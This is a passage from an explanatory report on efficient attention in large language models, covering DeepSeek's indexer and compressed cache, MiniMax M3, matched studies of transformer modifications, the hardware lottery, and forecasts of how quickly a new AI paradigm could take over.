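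On the word-extraction part of RULER, this converted model lost 1.35 points, whereas M2 had lost 18 points on a similar test with sliding windows. The models and test mixes differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that learned selection preserves much more. Lai and colleagues acknowledged that long-context retrieval was still a weakness. Their benchmark comparisons also stop at 128,000 tokens, an eighth of the length at which they reported the largest speed-ups.

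M3 has about 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, according to its MiniMax model card. When M3 came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its intelligence index, one more than Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and expected it to become the top open-weight model once MiniMax released the weights (*MiniMax-M3*, 2026). The firm's *MiniMax-M3* page now lists a score of 19 on a revised index, which isn't comparable with the old one, and rates the model below average for open-weight models of its size.

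M3 therefore meets the open-weight rule but almost certainly fails the strict one. MiniMax wrote that its data pipeline could now supply around 100 trillion tokens. Even if MiniMax had trained M3 on that many, the training compute would be 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual estimate, less than 3 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4.

### DeepSeek's indexer and compressed cache

DeepSeek had adopted learned selection before MiniMax did. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small network called the lightning indexer, which is unrelated to lightning attention. It scores each earlier token s for the current token t by

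I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

where j runs over a few small heads, and the weights w and queries q come from the current token. The model then applies its main attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For a token at position 100,000, that is about 2 per cent of the text. M3 selects whole blocks, while V3.2 selects individual tokens, which is more precise but harder to run efficiently.

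DeepSeek converted an existing model instead of training a new one. It first froze everything except the indexer and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate full attention. It then turned on selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3's training run, so a mistake would have wasted relatively little compute.

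Attention was the only change to the architecture, so the model can be compared fairly directly with its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek gave both models the same training after the conversion. In September 2025 they performed similarly on standard benchmarks and received similar ratings from users in a public arena. The sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test with long documents.

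The indexer's work still grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that at long contexts this work becomes a significant share of attention's total computation. DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, reduces the indexer's work by compressing the text before the indexer searches it. Its technical report describes two kinds of layer, which mostly alternate.

Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. Each merged entry is a weighted average that also includes the previous four tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. The weights depend on the tokens. The indexer selects the best merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into one entry and skips the indexer, since so few entries remain that the model can attend to them all. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens without compression, because nearby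 words matter most and a token can't use the compressed entry for its own unfinished group.

| Attention | Tokens per entry | Entries for a million tokens | Entries that each token reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| V3.2 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| V4-Pro, compressed sparse | 4 | 250,000 | 1,024, plus the latest 128 tokens |
| V4-Pro, heavily compressed | 128 | 7,812 | 7,812, plus the latest 128 tokens |

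*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller V4-Flash, which selects 512 merged entries, has 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second.

With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations that V3.2 would need to generate a token, even though it has more active parameters (49 billion compared with 37 billion). Its KV cache is 10 per cent as large. V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, needs 10 per cent of the operations V3.2 would need, and its KV cache is 7 per cent as large.

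DeepSeek also reports that V4's cache is about 2 per cent the size of one in a common transformer design. By a rough calculation, V4 stores an average of about 74 bytes per token and layer, compared with 4,096 in the common design. Each V4 entry takes 576 bytes, which works out to 144 bytes per token in one kind of layer and 4.5 in the other. Most of the saving comes from compression. V4 also stores most numbers in one byte instead of two, but with two bytes throughout, its cache would still be only about 3 per cent the size of the common design's.

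The effect on quality is harder to judge for V4 than for V3.2, because V4 also has new training data, a different optimiser and hyper-connections between its layers. Its good benchmark results therefore can't be credited to the attention. V4-Flash trained with full attention for its first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro for longer. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention once the training texts reached 64,000 tokens in length.

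### What changed after 2020

The most important change was the increase in text length. At GPT-3's width, attention takes 3 per cent as much computation as the rest of a layer at 2,048 tokens, but about 14 times as much at a million tokens. Agents, which call tools and read the results over many steps, produce texts of this length. In one MiniMax test, M3 worked on a piece of GPU code for about 24 hours and made 1,959 tool calls, each of which could add its output to the text the model had to process.

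The savings also shifted from training to inference. In 2020 researchers mostly wanted to train on longer inputs. By 2025 reasoning models were generating tens of thousands of tokens per answer, and a transformer with full attention rereads its whole KV cache for each token. V4's figure of 27 per cent is for generating a token, not training. A developer with many users can therefore justify a new kind of attention even if it hardly reduces the cost of training.

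Hardware had been another obstacle. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) still described sparse attention as much less efficient on GPUs than dense attention. Lai and colleagues designed M3's selection and its GPU code together. For each block of text, their code gathers all the queries that selected it, so the GPU loads the block once and reuses it. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, supported M3 from its release, including prefix caching and speculative decoding, two of the features that Sun had found difficult with linear attention. M3 can use an ordinary KV cache and skip most of it during the computation, so the surrounding software needs few changes. Unlike V4, however, it doesn't make the cache smaller.

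Learning from data which tokens to attend to probably matters as much as any of these. Fixed windows and random hashing can miss a relevant passage, while a trained index can learn to select the tokens that full attention was using. The index can also be added to a finished model, so a laboratory can try it without committing a full training run to it.

### Descendants and designs with the same goal

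Whether these models count as late successes for the 2020 designs depends on how strictly one defines a descendant.

| Mechanism in a large model | Closest earlier design | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's banded layers, 2020 | Sparse Transformer, 2019 | Direct descendant |
| Sliding-window layers, 2025 | Sparse Transformer, 2019, and Longformer, 2020 | Descendant |
| MiniMax's lightning attention, 2025 | Linear attention, 2020 | Descendant |
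| DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer, 2025 | Reformer, 2020 | Same goal |
| DeepSeek-V4's compression, 2026 | Linformer, 2020 | Same goal |
| M3's block selection, 2026 | Reformer, 2020 | Same goal |

Lightning attention uses the same regrouped product and running sum as the 2020 version, with better GPU code and a few added softmax layers. The case that V3.2's indexer descends from the Reformer is much weaker. Both look for the keys most relevant to a query, but the Reformer used random hashing to avoid scoring every pair, while the indexer scores every pair using small vectors. On a literal reading of the definition, V3.2 and M3 don't have efficient attention, because they avoid only the full-sized comparison. Lai and colleagues trace M3's closest relatives to four designs from 2025 and don't include the Reformer in their survey of earlier work.

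V4 and the Linformer both shorten the list of keys and values. The Linformer compressed a whole passage at once, including later tokens. V4 instead merges small groups of earlier tokens, so the list still grows with the text and no token can use information from later ones.

This affects estimates of adoption lag. Learned selection reached a leading open-weight model within the same year if it is a new design from 2025, but took more than five years if it descends from the Reformer. The first reading fits the technical evidence better, but it also means the Reformer failed, and a forecaster who counts the quick success has to count that failure too.

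### Closed models

GPT-3 is still the clearest case of efficient attention in a frontier training run, because OpenAI published the layout of its layers. Much less is known about the closed models that followed. The M1 report states that nearly all competitive reasoning models in mid-2025 still relied on traditional attention, but MiniMax could not check this for closed models. The report names one exception, Tencent's Hunyuan-T1, which uses a state-space design called Mamba, and adds that Tencent had disclosed few details.

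Outsiders can't tell which kind of attention a model uses from its context length. MiniMax attributed the growth of context windows up to early 2025 mainly to faster GPUs and better code for exact attention. Higher prices for long inputs aren't reliable evidence either, since MiniMax charges more for inputs above 512,000 tokens even though M3's attention is sparse. Developers of closed models with million-token contexts have a strong reason to use some form of efficient attention, and several probably do, but under either rule their models should be listed as "unknown".

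## Why small-scale gains disappear: matched comparisons and rival explanations

MiniMax gave up lightning attention because its large model did worse at reasoning than the company had predicted from small experiments. Most designs were never tested at large scale. The early evidence for them came from their inventors, who chose the baseline, the tasks and the training settings. In a matched comparison, researchers remove most of that freedom by training several designs with the same data, compute and recipe. Between 2021 and 2026, four groups of researchers made such comparisons, covering dozens of designs.

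### More than 40 modifications in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the best-known models stayed close to the 2017 original. To find out why, Narang, Fedus and colleagues put more than 40 of the changes into one codebase at Google (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). They kept the training settings fixed and, where they could, gave each modified model the same parameter count or the same amount of computation as an ordinary transformer.

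The baseline had 223 million parameters and trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to answer questions, summarise news articles and take SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They also trained separate models to translate English into German. To measure chance variation, they ran the first eighth of training five times for every design. The baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across those runs.

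| Change | Parameters (millions) | Final loss | SuperGLUE score | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 223 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 1× |
| SwiGLU activation | 223 | 1.789 | 76.0 | 1.01× |
| RMS normalisation | 223 | 1.821 | 75.5 | 1.05× |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 1,100 | 1.758 | 75.4 | 0.91× |
| Product-key memory | 421 | 1.798 | 75.2 | 0.07× |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 1.863 | 73.7 | 0.88× |
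| Transparent attention | 223 | 1.874 | 54.3 | 0.95× |
| Lightweight convolution | 224 | 1.989 | 63.1 | 1.16× |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 2.053 | 70.1 | 0.25× |

SwiGLU adds a learned gate to the small network in each layer, and RMS normalisation is a simpler way of rescaling vectors. Most of the other changes didn't help or made results worse. Most of those that helped were minor or added parameters or computation. A few of the helpful changes had been developed in the same codebase, where their inventors had presumably tuned them. Coding errors probably don't explain the failures, because the researchers asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

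The fixed settings are a more serious worry. Fedus and colleagues tested their effect on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried improved on the first result, and they took this as a sign of how hard such models are to tune. Early in training, the best configuration lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Tuning, together with a slightly larger model, therefore closed about 60 per cent of the gap, so an untuned comparison can make a design look more than twice as far behind as it is.

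The study's results predicted later adoption rather well. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation are now standard in open models, and the flagship models from DeepSeek and MiniMax are mixtures of experts. The study may have encouraged some of that adoption, but the agreement still suggests that a careful comparison can be informative even at 223 million parameters.

### Rankings that change with size

A comparison at one size can't show whether a lead will grow or shrink. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models, again in one codebase. The models had between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, though only mixtures of experts had more than 3 billion. For eleven of the twelve architectures in the main results table (the paper counts ten), the researchers fitted a line to performance against compute. A higher slope means that performance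 improves faster as compute increases.

| Architecture | Main difference from the transformer | Slope, loss | Slope, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Applies the same layers repeatedly | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| GLU-Transformer | Adds a gate to the small network | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Funnel Transformer | Shortens the text as it moves up the layers | 0.47 | 0.22 |
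| Evolved Transformer | Uses a layout from an automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Combines several predictions of the next token | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Lightweight convolution | Replaces attention with a convolution | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Mixes positions with fixed learned weights | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | Uses linear attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | Uses a mixture of experts | 0.23 | 0.14 |
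| ALBERT | Shares parameters between layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Dynamic convolution | Uses a filter that depends on the input | – | – |

The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope on both measures, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Evolved Transformer's loss curve crossed the ordinary transformer's. Its smallest version had a lower loss than the smallest transformer (2.45 against 2.47), but its largest version had a higher loss than the largest transformer (1.55 against 1.49).

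Increasing the Performer from about 220 million to 740 million parameters lowered its loss by 2.7 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the transformer. The Performer's score on SQuAD, a test of questions about a passage, fell from 37.8 to 30.8 over the same step. Tay and colleagues used a simpler version of the Performer without the random features that estimate the softmax, so their results don't establish how the original would have scaled.

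The MLP-Mixer did worse on language tests as it grew, even though its loss improved, so a laboratory that watched only the loss would have kept scaling it up. Tay and colleagues used the Mixer only in the half of the network that reads the input. As they enlarged the model from 67 million to 2.9 billion parameters, its loss fell steadily from 2.15 to 1.61, while its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell from 65.4 to 57.3.

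The Switch Transformer's low slope shows that such fits can mislead. Its loss was lower than the transformer's at the four smaller sizes. The slope was low because the smallest version was already far ahead and because the largest was poorly configured, which Tay and colleagues acknowledged. Rejecting mixtures of experts because of that slope would have been a mistake, since they became one of the most successful changes of the decade.

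### Newer modifications and the noise floor

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with changes published between 2020 and 2026. They tested 19 modifications, although the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 23 billion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The main measure was the average score on 12 standard tests.

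Two training runs of the same model give slightly different scores, because the initial parameters are random. To measure this noise floor, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent. The mean is 48.29 and the standard deviation 0.21. They then expressed each modification's result as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

z = (score − 48.29) / 0.21

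A z above 2 or below −2 occurs by chance about 5 per cent of the time. With 19 modifications, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so each modification has to pass a threshold of 0.26 per cent, which corresponds to a z of about 3.

| Modification | Score at 1.2 billion (%) | z | Score at 3 billion (%) |
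|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 49.2 | 4.5 | 50.8 |
| HybridNorm | 49.0 | 3.2 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | 48.8 | 2.5 | 51.3 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | 48.6 | 1.6 | 51.6 |
| Baseline | 48.3 | 0 | 49.9 |
| Hyper-connections, simplified | 46.3 | −9.8 | Diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | 32.2 | −77.7 | 31.9 |

Six modifications had a z above 2, but only Softpick and HybridNorm passed the corrected test. Softpick sets attention weights to zero if they are below average. HybridNorm rescales vectors before attention but after the small network that follows it. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down (diverged) and produced no usable model. Zhao and colleagues repeated the run twice with different random starts, and it diverged each time within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps.

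Even these two passes are less secure than they look, because a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick three times, so they could apply a test that allows for this uncertainty, which gave a p-value of 0.0053. They argued that the test needs no correction because it concerns a single method. But they had chosen Softpick for extra runs because it did well, and multiplying the p-value by 19 to correct for that selection gives 0.10, which misses the usual threshold.

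The results at 3 billion parameters were more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven of the promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, including two that had been indistinguishable from it at 1.2 billion. There was only one baseline run at 3 billion, and an unlucky run would inflate every gain. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce gains this large if the noise is similar to that at 1.2 billion. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth of the seven, so the smaller test was a poor guide to which modification would help most.

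### Sigmoid attention's 16-point drop

Sigmoid attention had a loss of 2.547, only 2.4 per cent worse than the baseline's 2.489, but scored 16 points lower on the tests. The largest fall was on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, often by finding it earlier in the text. The baseline got 42 per cent right and the sigmoid version almost none.

Softmax lets a strong match take most of the weight. Zhao and colleagues' sigmoid version instead passes each score through a function σ, which returns a number between 0 and 1, and divides by the length of the text, n:

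weight = σ(score + b) / n

where b is a learned number that starts at zero. No weight can therefore exceed 1/n. In the earlier example for linear attention, where one match scored 8 and 1,000 other tokens scored 0, softmax gave the match 75 per cent of the weight. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the sigmoid version at the start of training gives it 0.1 per cent and gives the others 49 per cent between them. Training can lower b and shrink the other weights, but the match can never get more than 0.1 per cent.

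This hardly affects the loss, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens are predictable from the words just before them. In Arora and colleagues' study, the recall tokens, on which Hyena fell behind, made up only 6.4 per cent of ordinary text, so a model can fail badly on them and still have a respectable average. Transparent attention had shown a similar pattern in 2021, when its loss was 2 per cent higher than the baseline's but its SuperGLUE score was 17 points lower.

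A 2.4 per cent gap in loss is also larger than it sounds, because under the example scaling law used earlier, the baseline could have reached the sigmoid version's loss with about 37 per cent less compute. The explanation based on sharp focus is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues report drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests. Together with LAMBADA, these tests account for at most 11 of the 16 points.

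The division by n may also have caused more of the problem than the sigmoid did. Subtracting the logarithm of n from each score would keep the initial weights just as small without imposing the limit. The match in the example would then get a weight of 0.74. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sigmoid attention in general.

### Hyper-connections: below baseline in one test, in a flagship model in another

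Hyper-connections did badly in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, and DeepSeek uses a version of them in its largest models. They change the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to its input, x ← x + F(x), so that information can pass through many layers unchanged. Hyper-connections keep several copies of x, usually four, and learn how to combine them. If the rows of X are the copies, each layer computes

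X ← B X + C F(A X)

A holds the weights for combining the copies into one input for the layer, B mixes the copies, and C determines how much of the layer's output goes to each copy. The layer stays the same size, so the extra arithmetic is negligible.

In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested hyper-connections at ByteDance on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, using four copies of the hidden state lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.781 after 500 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters learned 1.8 times as fast as its baseline. The researchers saw no sudden jumps in the loss during their 1-billion-parameter runs with hyper-connections and described training as more stable than without them.

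In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek found that the loss of a 27-billion-parameter model jumped at around step 12,000. The signal passes through a different mixing matrix at each layer, and nothing stops the matrices from amplifying it. The researchers measured peak amplification of about 3,000 times. Amplifying a signal by 14 per cent at each layer would multiply it by about 2,600 over 60 layers.

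The constrained version, mHC, forces every entry of B to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one. The matrix can then average the copies but can't increase their total. With two copies holding 10 and 2, a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) gives 9.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 12. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds for any number of layers. In practice the method enforces the sums only approximately, and the largest amplification was about 1.6.

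| Test, 27 billion parameters | Baseline | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), % | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics), % | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions), % | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts), % | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The unconstrained design was unstable but beat the baseline on all eight tests that Xie and colleagues reported. The constrained design, mHC, beat the unconstrained one on seven of them. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V4, both V4 models use mHC, so a descendant of hyper-connections met the open-weight rule about 19 months after the first paper. V4 included too many other changes for anyone to tell how much mHC contributed.

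Zhao and colleagues attribute their own result partly to scale. They incorrectly state that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections and that Zhu and colleagues reported gains at that size. Zhu and colleagues' largest language models had 7 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues cite V3 as an example of ordinary residual connections, and the V4 report lists mHC among the changes made since V3. The original gains appeared at 1 billion parameters, so a 1.2-billion-parameter model should have been large enough to show them.

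A better explanation is that Zhao and colleagues tested a different design. Their code couldn't support mixing between copies, so they used one ordinary copy and one that tracked a slow-moving average of the layers' outputs. But the mixing is the part that matters most. Xie and colleagues found that the mixing matrix alone provided 0.022 of the full design's 0.027 improvement in loss, and Zhu and colleagues found that leaving the connections between copies untrained raised the loss by 0.021.

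Leaving out the useful part explains why there was no gain, but not why the model scored below the baseline and later diverged. That probably happened because the training settings were not tuned for it. Zhu and colleagues had rescaled some of the initial weights and exempted some connection weights from weight decay, a penalty on large values. Zhao and colleagues gave every model the same settings, which suited the ordinary transformer, and acknowledged that tuning might have stabilised the designs that diverged. Nobody has tested the simplified version with better settings.

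### Good designs that look ordinary in small tests

Small tests can also undervalue a design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, using models with up to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate for each kind of network and measured the transformer's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain. If the LSTM needs compute C to reach a given loss and the transformer needs C / f(C), the gain is f(C).

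To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. If the trend also held at higher losses, the two designs would need equal compute at a loss of about 7.4, so the LSTM could have done better in a small enough trial. Gundlach and colleagues note that some designs might do worse than the standard one in small tests and better at scale.

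Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable 2023 model, gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. This estimate is very uncertain because the experiments probably stopped near 10¹⁷ FLOP, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the result. The comparison may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

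Most changes made within the transformer since 2017 saved less than half the compute, and the saving stayed about the same as models grew. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of all the changes tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but the combined gain was only 7.9 times. Some changes evidently solve the same problem, so a modification that helped an old baseline may add nothing to a newer one, even if the original experiment was sound.

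### Weak baselines and chance

Weak baselines explain some of the lost gains. Capsule networks lost their lead on distorted digits when Gu and colleagues gave the competing convolutional network a standard pooling layer. Hyena fell behind the transformer in 2023, and more than half of that gap came from a better transformer recipe.

Chance adds to the problem because successful experiments are more likely to be published. If 20 groups each test a design that makes no real difference, and only the group with the best result publishes, that result will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the baseline. With the noise that Zhao and colleagues measured, that is a gain of 0.4 points, nearly as large as four of their six apparent improvements.

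Neither explanation accounts for the larger effects. For example, Faria and Candido Junior still found in 2026 that the neural Turing machine had an advantage on inputs much longer than those in training.

### Poor scaling, or no lasting difference

Some designs have a real advantage in small models but lose it in larger ones. The Evolved Transformer lost its advantage within the range that Tay and colleagues tested, and MiniMax's fitted curves for its hybrid attention converge in the same way. Instability is a separate problem because researchers can sometimes fix it, as they did for hyper-connections by constraining a single matrix. No simple fix is known for a curve that flattens too early.

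The essayist Gwern Branwen argues more generally that an architecture's built-in assumptions matter less as models grow, provided that signals and gradients can pass through the network without exploding or dying out. He thinks that designs can fail in many ways but that the ones that work end up much alike. If so, a small-scale gain would disappear without the new design being any worse than the old one. Branwen also thinks that much better architectures exist, with steeper scaling curves, and that researchers haven't found them yet.

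Hyper-connections fit this view well, since they failed the requirement that Branwen names and worked once DeepSeek had fixed the problem. It also fits that Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same scaling exponent for an early transformer and a modern one. The LSTM and the Performer are harder to reconcile with Branwen's view, because both fell further behind as compute grew. Branwen could reply that nobody has tuned them as thoroughly as the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this about the LSTM.

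If workable designs reach similar losses, laboratories will choose between them on speed and convenience, so hardware will matter a great deal.

### The hardware lottery

In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Much of the theory behind deep neural networks, for example, existed by the 1980s, but the networks became practical only after researchers began running them on GPUs, chips built for video games. On this account, the transformer won partly because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well.

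Poor compiler support may have held back capsules, though routing rarely made them more accurate anyway. Product-key memory is a clearer case. It should need only slightly more computation than an ordinary transformer, and it reached a lower loss in Fedus and colleagues' comparison. But their software had no efficient way to run it, so it trained 14 times more slowly, which would have deterred most researchers.

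DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections shows how much engineering can change the result. For each token, an ordinary residual connection moves about 3C numbers to and from memory, where C is the width of the layer. Hyper-connections with four copies of the residual stream move about 34C, or 11 times as much, although they add almost no arithmetic. Xie and colleagues wrote GPU code that combines several steps, recomputed some values instead of storing them, and overlapped communication with computation. With these changes, mHC, DeepSeek's version of hyper-connections, added only 6.7 per cent to training time. A university group without specialist programmers might well have abandoned the same idea as too slow.

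However, hardware can't explain most of the failures in the matched comparisons. Fedus et al. and Zhao et al. trained every model for a fixed number of steps, regardless of how long each step took. Slowness therefore didn't lower a design's measured quality, but most designs still failed to beat the baseline.

### The cost of a large trial

Laboratories may also not adopt a good design because testing it properly costs too much. Tay and colleagues advised caution about committing an expensive run to a transformer with drastically modified attention, and suggested that this risk might explain why leading models of the time were so conventional. A trial using 1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

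A simple calculation gives an idea of the threshold. Suppose a trial costs a share t of the compute for the main run, and the design has a probability p of working and would then save a share s. The trial pays for itself if

p × s > t

If a trial costs 5 per cent of a training run's budget and has a 20 per cent chance of success, the design has to save more than 25 per cent of that budget for the trial to be worthwhile on average. Few modifications promise that much. The trial becomes more attractive if the saving carries over to later runs. However, a new design also needs its learning rate, data mix and software retuned, and this extra effort makes the trial less attractive, since the existing design has already had years of such tuning.

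If this explanation is right, laboratories should prefer changes they can test in stages. DeepSeek added its indexer to an already trained model using less compute than it took to train GPT-3, and then used learned selection again in V4. But cost doesn't explain well why RETRO wasn't adopted, because a laboratory could also have added it to an existing model.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

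The explanations overlap, and several may apply to one design, but they predict different results when someone repeats the comparison carefully.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Weak baseline or chance | The gain disappears at the original size, after equal tuning and repeated runs |
| Overlapping gains | The gain returns when the newer changes are removed from the baseline |
| Poor scaling | The gain is real at first but shrinks and then reverses in larger models, even with tuning at each size |
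| Differences that wash out | The gain shrinks towards zero and stays there |
| Hardware and software | The gain survives at equal FLOP but not at equal training time, and better code restores it |
| Cost of a trial | The gain survives both comparisons, but no laboratory has tried the design at scale |

A convincing experiment would give every design the same number of tuning runs at each size, because shared settings favour the design they came from. It would also need a wide range of compute. In the earlier example of crossing curves, the exponents differed by 0.005, which shifts the relative loss by 1.2 per cent over a tenfold range of compute and 3.5 per cent over a thousandfold range. Fedus and colleagues' baseline varied by about 0.2 per cent between runs. With one run of each design at each end of the range, the smaller shift would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise and the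 larger one would be clear, although tuning errors would make both harder to detect.

The MLP-Mixer and sigmoid attention show that loss can't be the only measure. The tests should also include recall from earlier text, where Hyena turned out to be weak, and reasoning over many steps, where MiniMax's hybrid turned out to be weak.

None of the four studies meets all these conditions. Tay and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes but did not report repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues measured noise but did no tuning, and Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate but used very small models. Laboratories that tried a design in a large run and dropped it could provide the most useful missing evidence, but they rarely publish such results. MiniMax explained why it had dropped its hybrid but gave no figures.

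## Forecasts based on the transformer, and what selection does to them

People who forecast how fast a new design could take over rarely use matched comparisons. They tend to start from the transformer's history or from a theory of what the next design will be like. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Steven Byrnes have each published a detailed forecast of this kind, as one step in an argument mainly about when AI might overtake people.

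### Alexander's estimate

In May 2026 Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to people who think that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. By a paradigm he means an advance as large as the transformer or deep learning. To estimate when the next one might arrive, he used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that expects whatever has lasted t years to last about t more. His figures match the formula

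chance of waiting more than x further years = t / (t + x)

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer. The formula then gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance of that size arrives within three years, an even chance that it arrives within nine, and a 25 per cent chance that it takes more than 27. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a 25 per cent chance within five years and an even chance within 16. He expects the real wait to be shorter than the formula implies because the number of AI researchers is growing fast.

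A new paradigm would then have to scale up. The transformer took five years to reach ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of that time went on scaling, and "we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it a lot of compute. He doesn't expect laboratories to take that risk while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have.

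Under the strict rule, the transformer reached the frontier after three years, with GPT-3. OpenAI spent part of the next two years on training with human examples and rankings, so already having a cluster would have saved only some of the five years. Much also depends on whether a laboratory is "willing to bet on it". Laboratories with large clusters could have bet on capsules, RETRO or Hyena, but as far as anyone knows, none has used one of these to build a leading general-purpose model.

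### Byrnes's estimate

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a much faster change. He estimates zero to two years between the next paradigm seeming irrelevant to human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

Byrnes bases this estimate on a proposed mechanism, not on past cases. He thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that language models lack it. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A learner that doesn't imitate has to start from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. He argues that by the time such a learner can do impressive things that language models can't, perhaps only 0 to 30 person-years of research remain. He contrasts this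 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress in which the same stage takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes also expects training to need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He cites 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which puts his forecast at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly what DeepMind used for the largest original RETRO, and a fifty-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A training run that small would never count as frontier training under the strict rule, so the lags of earlier designs aren't a direct test of his forecast.

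Byrnes's two years also start only once a paradigm has become relevant, which he writes takes a lot of work. He puts the whole wait at "probably 5 to 25 years", so a design could spend decades in small experiments without contradicting him. He uses the history of language models once, to argue that 2030 isn't too soon. By his account, language models of this kind didn't exist in 2018, five years before GPT-4. He thinks the next paradigm could move faster because it won't have to wait for huge data centres and a large pool of experts.

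### Greenblatt's reply: weaker versions come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply to Byrnes's post in its comments. He expects people to build weaker versions of the new paradigm before the complete one, and perhaps to combine them with language models, so progress would partly follow the old trends. He thinks the first useful versions would probably run on very large clusters. He expects someone with far more hardware to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

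Greenblatt thinks a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. He believes a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which still took many years of research to develop. He also doubts that a brain-like learner would have to learn without imitation, since developers could train it on human data too. From AlphaZero's results, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, as it has for frontier language models, that increase would take two to three and a half years, although a developer who already had a large cluster could go faster.

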